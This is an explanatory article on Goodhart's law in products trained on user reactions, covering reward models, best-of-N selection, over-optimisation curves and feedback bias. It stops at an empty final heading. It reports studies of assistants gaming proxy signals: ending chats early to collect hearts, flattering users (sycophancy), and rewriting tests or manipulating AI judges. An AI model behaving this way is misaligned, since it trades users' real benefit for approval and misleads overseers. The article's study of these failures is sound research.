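# Goodhart's law in systems optimised on user engagement or acceptance

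## How products learn from their users' reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chat assistant to write replies that users would mark with a heart. The version optimised most strongly for hearts used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. Users often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and the assistant had started to end conversations early.

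Feeds, chat assistants and coding tools all learn from their users' reactions. The company cannot directly count what it wants, for example that the user got useful help, so it optimises a proxy signal, a user reaction that it can count. Such signals are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. Some are engagement signals, which record how much people use a product, such as clicks, replies, minutes spent and return visits. Others are acceptance signals, which record that a user took or approved an output, as when a programmer keeps a suggested line of code or a reader presses the thumbs-up.

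### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and worked on an equation for how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship looked stable, and that the Bank used this to argue for lifting its direct limits on bank lending. If the equation held, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone.

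The Bank dropped the limits in 1971. Over the next two years broad money, the measure it watched most closely, grew far faster than the equation implied. Goodhart's explanation is that the banks, now free to compete, offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. A narrower measure of money continued to behave as before. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the equation almost always failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

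He turned this observation into a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In a footnote to his paper, he proposed "Goodhart's Law": whenever a government relies on "a previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes", the regularity will collapse. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists the paper in its research bibliography as the first reference to the law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) compares the versions on a web page, credits Strathern with making the law shorter and more general, and notes her debt to an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin.

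Machine learning fits Strathern's wording closely. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a model means adjusting it to improve a number, which makes the measure a target by definition. In Goodhart's example, bankers seeking profit undid the relationship, but a training procedure can do so without anyone having a motive, because it searches for whatever raises the number. Still, Goodhart's law describes a tendency rather than a strict law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising depends on how the measure and the goal differ, and they distinguish cases where over-optimising is merely useless from cases where it does harm.

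### The reaction loop

Products that learn from users' reactions follow much the same loop. The product shows an output, such as a video, a reply or a block of code, and logs what the user does next. It records a heart or a click as a one if the user gives it and a zero otherwise. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an assistant that observes what a person is doing on a computer and offers help unasked. Coco records a one when the user accepts the offer and a zero when the user rejects it. It also looks back for moments when it made no offer and the user then got stuck, though according to the paper these are only possible openings for help and do not prove what the user wanted.

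Written reactions need interpretation. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads the user's next message and scores the assistant's attempt from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right). It first checks whether the message gives a clear verdict. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count as verdicts, whereas a cruder system would record "thanks anyway" as praise.

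From the log the company trains a predictor. People who build chat assistants call it a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and a candidate reply and returns a score for how well people would receive it. The company needs one because it wants to grade outputs that no user has seen yet. If the log holds hearts or clicks, the reward model can estimate the probability of a heart or a click. If it holds comparisons, in which a person saw two replies to the same prompt and chose one, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain for statisticians. It ties the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B to the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

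P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people made come out as likely as possible.

A single choice reveals little about why a user preferred an answer. One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked whether the assistant knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The participant preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date but also much longer and more careful in tone, and the choice alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered. A reward model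 trained on many such pairs may come to treat length itself as a mark of quality, a risk that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, mentions.

The lightest way for the company to use the score is selection, or best-of-N, in which the assistant drafts several replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning goes further by adjusting the assistant itself. The assistant writes many replies, the reward model grades them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. After enough rounds, the assistant produces such replies without a selection step. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Optimisation pressure is how strongly they select or train on the score.

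Before a general release, the company can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions themselves. *InitGen* (2026) reports such a test on an assistant that suggests opening questions to users. The old and new generators ran over the same days with equal shares of traffic, and the new one got 99.5% more clicks in total. Clicks per suggestion shown rose by only about a fifth, and the rest of the gain came from more suggestions reaching the screen. The paper concludes that the new generator is superior, which is true of clicks, but clicks do not measure whether users got anything out of the conversation.

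If the new version wins, all users get it, and the log begins to fill with reactions to whatever the last round favoured. Products repeat this cycle at different speeds. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) describes conventional recommenders as offline learners, whose training leaves out the reactions that arrive after launch, and proposes a system that updates repeatedly as those reactions come in. Faster updates keep a product current but leave people less time to notice what the previous round changed.

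### Ranking items and writing text

The loop's effects depend on what the product can show the user. A recommender ranks items that already exist. If it learns to maximise clicks, it can promote the most clickable video in the catalogue, but someone must first have made that video. The catalogue does change over time, because suppliers respond to the ranking. Thomas and Uminsky describe a trade in fake clicks, reviews and followers that developed around recommendation systems. This adaptation happens outside the recommender and takes people time and money.

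An assistant writes each reply from scratch. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible replies a hundred fragments long. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest still include the same answer in every tone and at every length, with or without a compliment to the user, and any of these features may prompt a reaction. Unlike a news recommender, which cannot rewrite an article to flatter its reader, an assistant can flatter the user in every reply, and reinforcement learning will push it towards doing so if flattery scores well.

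Reactions are also harder to predict for a chat assistant than for a recommender. Liu and colleagues contrast standard ranking models, which compare a fixed collection of items, with reward models for chat, which score newly generated responses in context. A recommender can often correct a wrong guess about a popular video within hours, because thousands of people react to that same video. An assistant's exact reply may never appear again, so its reward model has to generalise from similar replies, and the similarity shrinks as training leads the assistant to produce more unusual ones.

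### Why companies use reactions

The main alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for chat assistants, in which paid annotators compare replies and a reward model learns from their choices. Liu and colleagues name the cost of annotation at scale as a main limitation of this method. Reactions cost almost nothing by comparison, because users supply them while using the product. Even a rare reaction can provide plenty of data. Meta's users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, yet the researchers gathered 100,000 messages with hearts to train on, which at that rate takes about 100 million messages.

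Han and colleagues also argue for relying on users rather than annotators, who apply rules written by researchers and whose goals and tastes may differ from those of users. This is fair, since a hired rater can judge whether a recipe reads well, but only the person who asked for it knows whether it suited the kitchen and the guests. The argument establishes that reactions come from the right people, but not how much those people reveal by pressing a heart. Han and colleagues are careful on this point, calling hearts a practical proxy and stating that they do not directly optimise user satisfaction.

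They were also following an established practice, since recommender companies had for years treated clicks and views as evidence of preference. Thomas and Uminsky cite a 2012 Google blog post in which the company took increased time spent watching YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found.

Other cheap substitutes for paid annotators include AI judges, which can compare replies, and automatic checkers, which can grade mathematics and code. According to Liu and colleagues, AI judges have their own biases, and checkers work only where an answer is objectively right or wrong, which leaves out tone and most of what makes a reply helpful. Neither gives a product team much information about its own users, which probably explains part of the appeal of reactions.

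### Two gaps between the score and the user

A high score can mislead in two separate ways, and writing on the subject often runs them together. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a single "proxy gap", the true objective minus the reward that the system trains on. They use it to explain reward hacking, which means raising the score by a route the designers did not intend. Where the reward is a predicted reaction, and with everything on one scale, their subtraction comes apart into two pieces:

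target − predicted reaction = (target − actual reaction) + (actual reaction − predicted reaction)

The piece on the right is the prediction gap, which arises when the reward model is wrong about how users will react. The other piece is the benefit gap, which arises when users' reactions are a poor guide to whether the product did them any good, however well the reward model predicts those reactions.

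The prediction gap tends to grow during training. A reward model can be accurate on the replies it learned from but wrong about the replies that training goes on to produce, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward-model generalisation gap. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe how the assistant's replies stop resembling those in the reward model's training data, and the score keeps climbing while the behaviour no longer matches what people prefer. This is usually called over-optimisation, meaning optimisation past the point where a higher score still improves the target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a small example in which users' true acceptance rate falls even though the reward looked predictive in training. A company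 can detect this kind of failure with an A/B test, because users do not react as the reward model predicted.

Even if a reward model predicted every heart perfectly, it would still train an assistant to collect hearts, and an A/B test that counted hearts would record a success whether or not users benefited. Meta's experiment came close to this situation. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly on hearts, predicted and actual heart rates had a correlation of 0.95. When the team did train on the prediction, real users gave up to 28% more hearts, while the assistant's helpfulness score fell by as much as 16%. That score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so it is also only a proxy for benefit. Still, poor prediction of hearts cannot be the main reason the score fell, because users did give more hearts.

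More data of the same kind therefore helps with only one of the two problems. New hearts, or a larger reward model trained on them, can narrow the prediction gap. But the log records a heart for a correct answer the same way as a heart for a warm goodbye, so a company that wants to tell them apart has to measure something else, such as by asking users a week later whether the advice worked.

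## What a click, a rating or an acceptance leaves out

Users' reactions are an imperfect measure of benefit even before anyone trains a system on them. Most users never react, and those who do usually react before they know whether the output helped them. Impulse, mood or the position of a button can also produce a click that has little to do with the quality of the output.

### Who reacts

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 programmers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, their conversations with it included about 36,000 turns, of which the programmers rated about 200, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people having little reason to interrupt their work to press a button.

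The few users who give feedback may not be typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied ones. That assumption can't hold everywhere, because a heart button collects only approval. Rating buttons may also miss some serious complaints. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave participants scenarios about faulty replies. Some of those given a potentially harmful reply skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only a vote.

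Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 users that they are wrong about something, and 10 of them press thumbs-up and 30 press thumbs-down. It agrees with another 1,000 users, of whom 30 press thumbs-up and 5 press thumbs-down. The recorded ratings are 25% positive for correction (10 of 40) and 86% positive for agreement (30 of 35), but they leave out the 1,925 users, over 96% of the total, who pressed nothing.

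The log could look the same even if 700 of the 1,000 users in each group were glad of the reply. In the corrected group, 10 of the 700 glad users might have pressed thumbs-up and 30 of the other 300 thumbs-down. In the other group, 30 of the 700 might have pressed thumbs-up and 5 of the 300 thumbs-down. The difference between 25% and 86% would then come entirely from who chose to rate the reply. Ten times as many ratings from the same sort of people would leave both percentages unchanged.

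*Correcting Selection Bias* proposes weighting the ratings on each topic by how common that topic is in all conversations. This helps if, say, users rate coding answers more often than recipes. But the method assumes that within a topic, the people who rate resemble those who don't. An assistant can correct or agree with users on any topic, so the weighting would not remove the difference in the example.

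Even when every user gives a rating, an assistant that corrects users can score badly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) created four personas by giving one model different instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the persona told to put accuracy before agreement ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model with no special instructions and 9% for a persona told to side with the user. 200 people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accurate persona and 4.41 for the model without special instructions.

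The accuracy test and the discussions covered different questions, so the participants were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The accurate persona may also have lost points for its tone. Neither of the two personas told to be agreeable scored significantly better than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users a good deal.

### What users know when they react

A user can rate an answer within seconds, but its benefit may take days to appear. *RLHS* (2025) gives the example of shopping assistants. According to the paper, developers train them on the customer's satisfaction with the conversation, not on whether the purchase met the customer's needs. An assistant can therefore score well by raising the customer's hopes.

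Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude suggest that users approve less of a harmful interaction once they recognise the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These interactions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the classifier also found signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not really theirs, the share fell well below average, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to the regret that users often express in such transcripts. Where it found signs that users had come to believe something false, the share stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it. The data come only from people who chose to rate, and nobody rated an alternative reply,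 so the comparison cannot show that the distortion itself caused the higher ratings.

A reply may also harm someone other than the person who rates it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical assistant. Those who used the sycophantic assistant rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict than those who used the more critical one. The other person in the conflict did not rate the replies. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether participants later apologised.

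Users don't notice some errors, so their ratings don't reflect them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. Nam and colleagues describe the same difficulty with code, where programmers can be satisfied by a plausible but subtly wrong answer or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. People tend to ask for help with what they know least about, where they are also least able to judge the answers.

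### Impulse and considered judgement

Even a well-informed user may click on things and wish they hadn't. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, quotes Schuster and Lazar on readers who fall for headlines about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now, but would rather not be the kind of person who does. The paper argues that behavioural data cannot reveal this second-order preference (a preference about one's own preferences). *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural logs over-represent fast, reactive choices, so a system trained on them learns mostly about those choices.

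In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict mathematically. They compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps, although the guest who emptied it may have been hoping the host would take it away. Like the host, the platform in their model tries to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

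Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at a stream of items, such as videos. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The averages for one visit are:

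items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the items that the reflective self wanted. The second covers the extra items that the impulsive self views, each of which subtracts W and adds no value. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects the net value to be negative.

For example, let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

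| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Viewing peaks at 15 items, when p is about 0.91, where the net value is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises time spent leaves the user no better off than if the platform did not exist. A platform that kept raising p would see steady growth and then a sudden loss of users.

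The platform could also have reached nine items per visit with content that held the reflective self's interest for longer. With q at about 0.89 and p at zero, the user again views nine items, but the visit is worth 18 instead of 6. Average viewing time is the same in both cases, so an A/B test on it could not distinguish them. Viewing time and value can also diverge without any impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when one short video would have answered their question.

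The model is theoretical and assumes that users correctly forecast what a visit will be worth to them, which is why the value never falls below zero. Someone who forecasts badly could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. Users can try to retrain the platform, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which uses a similar pair of selves, finds that they have to give up some visits to do so. If the reflective self always engages, the algorithm has no incentive to change what it recommends.

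### One reaction, several causes

The same reaction can mean different things in different circumstances. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, note that Twitter users marked tweets as favourites to bookmark them or to end a conversation, much as Meta's users left hearts when saying goodbye. Once Twitter began to play videos automatically, a "watched" video was presumably weaker evidence of the viewer's interest. Reactions also depend on the user's state of mind. Nam and colleagues list stress and personality among the influences on how programmers address an assistant, and a busy programmer may dismiss a suggestion that they would have welcomed a minute later. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that negative feedback is frequent in the later turns of a chat, so users may react badly to a decent reply because earlier ones irritated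 them.

Milli and colleagues treat this as a measurement problem. Social scientists often measure things nobody can observe directly, such as political ideology, by modelling how they affect things people can observe. Similarly, the paper treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation, and estimates the probability that the user valued it given everything the user did.

The designer has to supply an anchor and a Bayesian network. The anchor is a behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. For Twitter's notifications, Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who pressed it had valued the tweet. The Bayesian network is a diagram of which behaviours depend on which. For instance, a user must open a tweet before replying to it.

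The anchor then gives the other behaviours their meaning. In simplified form, for users who had the same chance to press the button:

share of repliers who did not value the tweet = (rate of "See less often" among repliers) / (rate among all users who did not value it)

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of users who don't value a tweet press the button, but only 0.2% of users who reply to it do. Then about 10% of repliers did not value the tweet. Nobody can directly observe the real rate among users who don't value a tweet, so the team estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed had no value, with notifications that an algorithm had chosen, half of which they assumed users valued.

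They fitted the model to three days of notification data from millions of users. A click raised the probability of value from 0.5 to 0.65, a reply raised it to 0.93 and a retweet to 0.96. A long stay in the app raised it to 0.91 if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only to 0.64 if the user was already in the app when they clicked it.

These numbers depend heavily on the diagram. An earlier version didn't account for people's tendency to open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, and in that version a click lowered the probability of value to 0.32. Milli and colleagues added the missing link partly because the results looked wrong, so the sensible ordering that followed is only weak evidence that the final model is right. They recommend other checks, including interviews about why users act as they do and comparisons with survey answers,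 but do not carry them out in the paper. The method also cannot recover anything that users' behaviour doesn't reflect; for example, a user who is happily misinformed has no reason to press "See less often".

### When behaviour is the better guide

What people say they want can mislead too. Someone may tell a survey that they want more foreign news because it sounds respectable, when they want football results and are glad to get them. A feed that followed the survey would serve this person worse than one that followed their clicks. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) addressed this risk by asking young adults whose stated preferences didn't match their behaviour to design a feed for a fictional person. This reduces the pressure to look good, but it may also draw out what participants think a feed ought to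 contain rather than what they would enjoy.

The findings on flattery can be read in a similar way. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expect of AI, yet participants in their own study rated the more accurate persona lower. People may overstate how much they want the truth, though those ratings were also questionnaire answers. Sharma and colleagues also say that the favourable ratings they found could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

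Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. A critic could reply that an evening of silly videos may be what a tired person wanted, and that the regret afterwards is the less honest reaction. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves prove that maximising time spent gives users nearly as much value as they could get if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. To find out whether this holds for a given platform, they suggest comparing engagement with satisfaction surveys, which many platforms already run. Surveys produce far less data, but enough to show whether changes that raise engagement tend to raise satisfaction too.

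In the model, return visits are better evidence of value than minutes spent, because impulse can prolong a visit but only the reflective self decides to begin one. Users may still return to something that is bad for them if they don't know that it is. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, said they would be more likely to return to the sycophantic assistant.

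## How optimisation turns a small measurement error into a large one

A company can tolerate an imperfect signal if it only monitors it. If users leave slightly too many hearts on warm replies, the average number of hearts per reply is slightly too high. Once the company selects replies by their hearts, the errors no longer average out, because the selected replies tend to be those whose hearts overstate their quality. The damage depends on the kind of error and on how strongly the company optimises.

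### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random noise. Suppose a team tests 1,000 greetings and keeps the one with the most thumbs-up. The winner is probably good, but it probably also got lucky, perhaps with a cheerful group of testers, and it will do less well after release. Every inexact measure has this problem, because selecting for a high score also selects for error.

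In extremal Goodhart, the signal tracks the goal over the observed range, but optimisation moves the system outside that range. If answers between 50 and 200 words get better with length, a reward model trained on them will also give a high score to a 3,000-word answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the first two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

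Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the signal without changing what made it correlate with the goal. For example, satisfied users often ask a follow-up question, so the number of messages per conversation may correlate with satisfaction. If an assistant starts ending every reply with a question, users will send more messages without being any more satisfied.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Sellers of fake clicks exploit a feed's engagement metric in a similar way. A trained model can also be the other party. Wang and colleagues list rewriting software tests and manipulating AI judges among their reward-hacking patterns.

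### A worked example

Several of these effects show up in a small model of best-of-N selection, in which an assistant sends the highest-signal draft out of n. Each draft has a quality q and an agreeable tone b, which covers praise and agreement. Both vary from draft to draft as independent standard normal variables, which means that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0, and about two thirds of drafts fall between −1 and 1. Users react equally to both, but only quality helps them:

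signal = q + b

value to the user = q − b²/2

A little warmth carries almost no penalty (0.125 at b = 0.5), but at b = 3 the penalty is 4.5, more than the quality of almost any draft could offset. Coldness is penalised too, since b² is positive when b is negative.

How much is a reply with signal s worth on average? Let x be the difference q − b. Then q = (s + x)/2 and b = (s − x)/2. When two independent normal variables have the same spread, their sum carries no information about their difference, so x averages 0 and x² averages 2 whatever s is. Squaring b gives (s² − 2sx + x²)/4, which averages (s² + 2)/4. Therefore:

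average value at signal s = s/2 − (s² + 2)/8 = 1/4 − (s − 2)²/8

Value rises until the signal reaches 2 and falls after that. About 92% of drafts have a signal below 2, and among these a higher signal goes with a better reply on average. Across all drafts, the correlation between signal and value is 0.58. A company that tested the signal on ordinary drafts could reasonably conclude that it works.

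Selection concentrates on the other 8%. Let S be the average signal of the winning draft. The average of s² is then S² plus the variance of the winning signal, and so:

average value = S/2 − (S² + variance)/8 − 1/4

The signal has a standard deviation of √2, so S is √2 times the expected largest of n standard normal draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates that expected value for n up to 200. It is 1.029 for 4 draws, 1.766 for 16 and 2.508 for 100. For 1,000 draws, the exact integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives 3.241. The variances come from a similar integral. The last column of the table shows a different case, in which tone is harmless and value is q.

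| Drafts (n) | Average signal | Variance of signal | Average value | Average value if tone is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.37 | −0.10 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 0.25 | −0.62 | 2.29 |

For 16 drafts, the formula gives 2.50/2 − (6.25 + 0.59)/8 − 0.25, or about 0.15. (Recalculating other rows from the rounded entries can shift the last digit by one.) Value peaks at about 0.16 with 10 drafts. With 1,000 drafts, the user is worse off than with one random draft, even though the signal has risen throughout.

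This happens because half of any increase in the signal comes from quality and half from tone, and the harm from tone grows faster as tone rises. As the signal goes from 1 to 2, the typical reply gains 0.5 in quality, while its tone goes from 0.5 to 1 and does an extra 0.375 of harm, so the user gains slightly. Going from 4 to 5 adds another 0.5 in quality, but tone goes from 2 to 2.5 and does an extra 1.125 of harm, so the user is worse off. Between the first and last rows of the table, the average harm from tone grows from 0.5 to about 2.9 because the amount of selection increases, even though the flaw in the signal stays the same.

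### Errors that only slow progress

In the last column of the table, tone is pure noise, so only regressional Goodhart remains. The average value keeps rising with more drafts, but it is always half the signal, so a company that treated the signal as the true value would expect twice the benefit users receive. With 1,000 drafts, selecting on quality directly would have produced a value of 3.24 instead of 2.29.

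Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and noise:

share of a signal lead that is real = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise have equal variances, on average half of the gain in measured score is a real gain in quality. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of quality, its variance is nine times as large and the share falls to one tenth. More selection still improves quality when the share is small, but it yields less improvement for the same computing time.

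This reassuring result holds only if the noise has thin tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that over-optimising can do harm when the tails are long. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If such an error is independent of value, and value has a much thinner tail, then demanding an ever higher signal eventually returns value to its level without selection.

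Time spent could plausibly behave this way. Suppose a few people fall asleep with an app open and log ten hours. A team that looks for the videos with the longest single sessions will find the ones that were playing when people fell asleep, which will be about as good as any others. Likes can't distort the log as badly, because each one counts as one at most. But a reward model's score usually has no such limit, and Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a penalty for drifting from the starting model does not rule out this failure.

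They also tested two publicly available reward models on 30,000 sequences of random word fragments, and tested the larger one on another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a near-bell curve, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring sequences found none with scores extreme enough to matter. These results suggest that the two models' errors are also thin-tailed, but a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

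Even when the error has thin tails, stronger selection can lower value if the error depends on value. In the worked example nothing is heavy-tailed, but value still falls because tone raises the signal and lowers the value. The dependence can be much subtler, as in an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues. Users' reactions match quality exactly for very good and very bad replies, but vary widely around it for middling ones. The reactions are right on average at every level of quality, but the highest signals come almost entirely from middling replies whose reactions happened to be far above their quality. Stronger selection therefore eventually favours middling replies over excellent ones.

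### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure carefully how true reward changes as a language model optimises a proxy. Using people would have required an enormous number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-type models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

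They measured optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from where it began. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which makes d about 0.80 for 4 drafts and 2.43 for 1,000. Two formulas fitted the gold scores, measured as gains over the starting model:

best-of-N: gain in true reward = d(α − βd)

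reinforcement learning: gain in true reward = d(α − β log d)

Both formulas describe a rise followed by a fall, where α is how quickly optimisation helps at first and β is how quickly the benefit erodes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the benefit eroded more slowly. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

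With α = 1.12 and β = 0.48, the best-of-N formula reproduces the gains over a single draft in the worked example's table to within about 0.01, because the signal grows roughly in proportion to d and value is a quadratic function of the signal. The match helps to explain the shape of the curves, but it doesn't mean that agreeable tone caused the fall in the experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as replies moved away from those the proxy was trained on.

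"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also estimates the effect of collecting fresh labels. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which the experiments did not test. Retraining would not recover losses from ordinary noise.

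These experiments used models from 2022, so their values of α and β can't be assumed to apply to current systems. Distances from the starting model aren't comparable between methods either, since reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-N for the same improvement, yet reached a higher peak. The gold model was by definition right about what was good, so the curves show the prediction gap but not the benefit gap, which is the difference between what people approve of and what helps them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of labellers who choose an answer that only appears to match what they wanted.

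### What the signal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the benefit gap more directly. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another.

The paper's example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents the user's limited attention. The designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality because the other two are harder to measure.

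Suppose the feed starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 17.6. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, so optimisation raises those two and lowers the others. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the best possible, but the proxy is 10 and can still increase. It reaches its maximum of 14.1 when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then also 14.1, lower than at the start.

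Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes total value below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included. The main condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if each further improvement in an attribute is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of the others. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the feed example, the loss stopped at 14.1 because nothing could go below zero.

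An assistant faces a similar trade-off, since the space and attention it uses for praise can't be used for information. But the theorem describes where optimisation leads if it never stops, not how soon the losses begin. It also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they revise the proxy often enough, provided that the system changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources.

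### When more drafts must do harm

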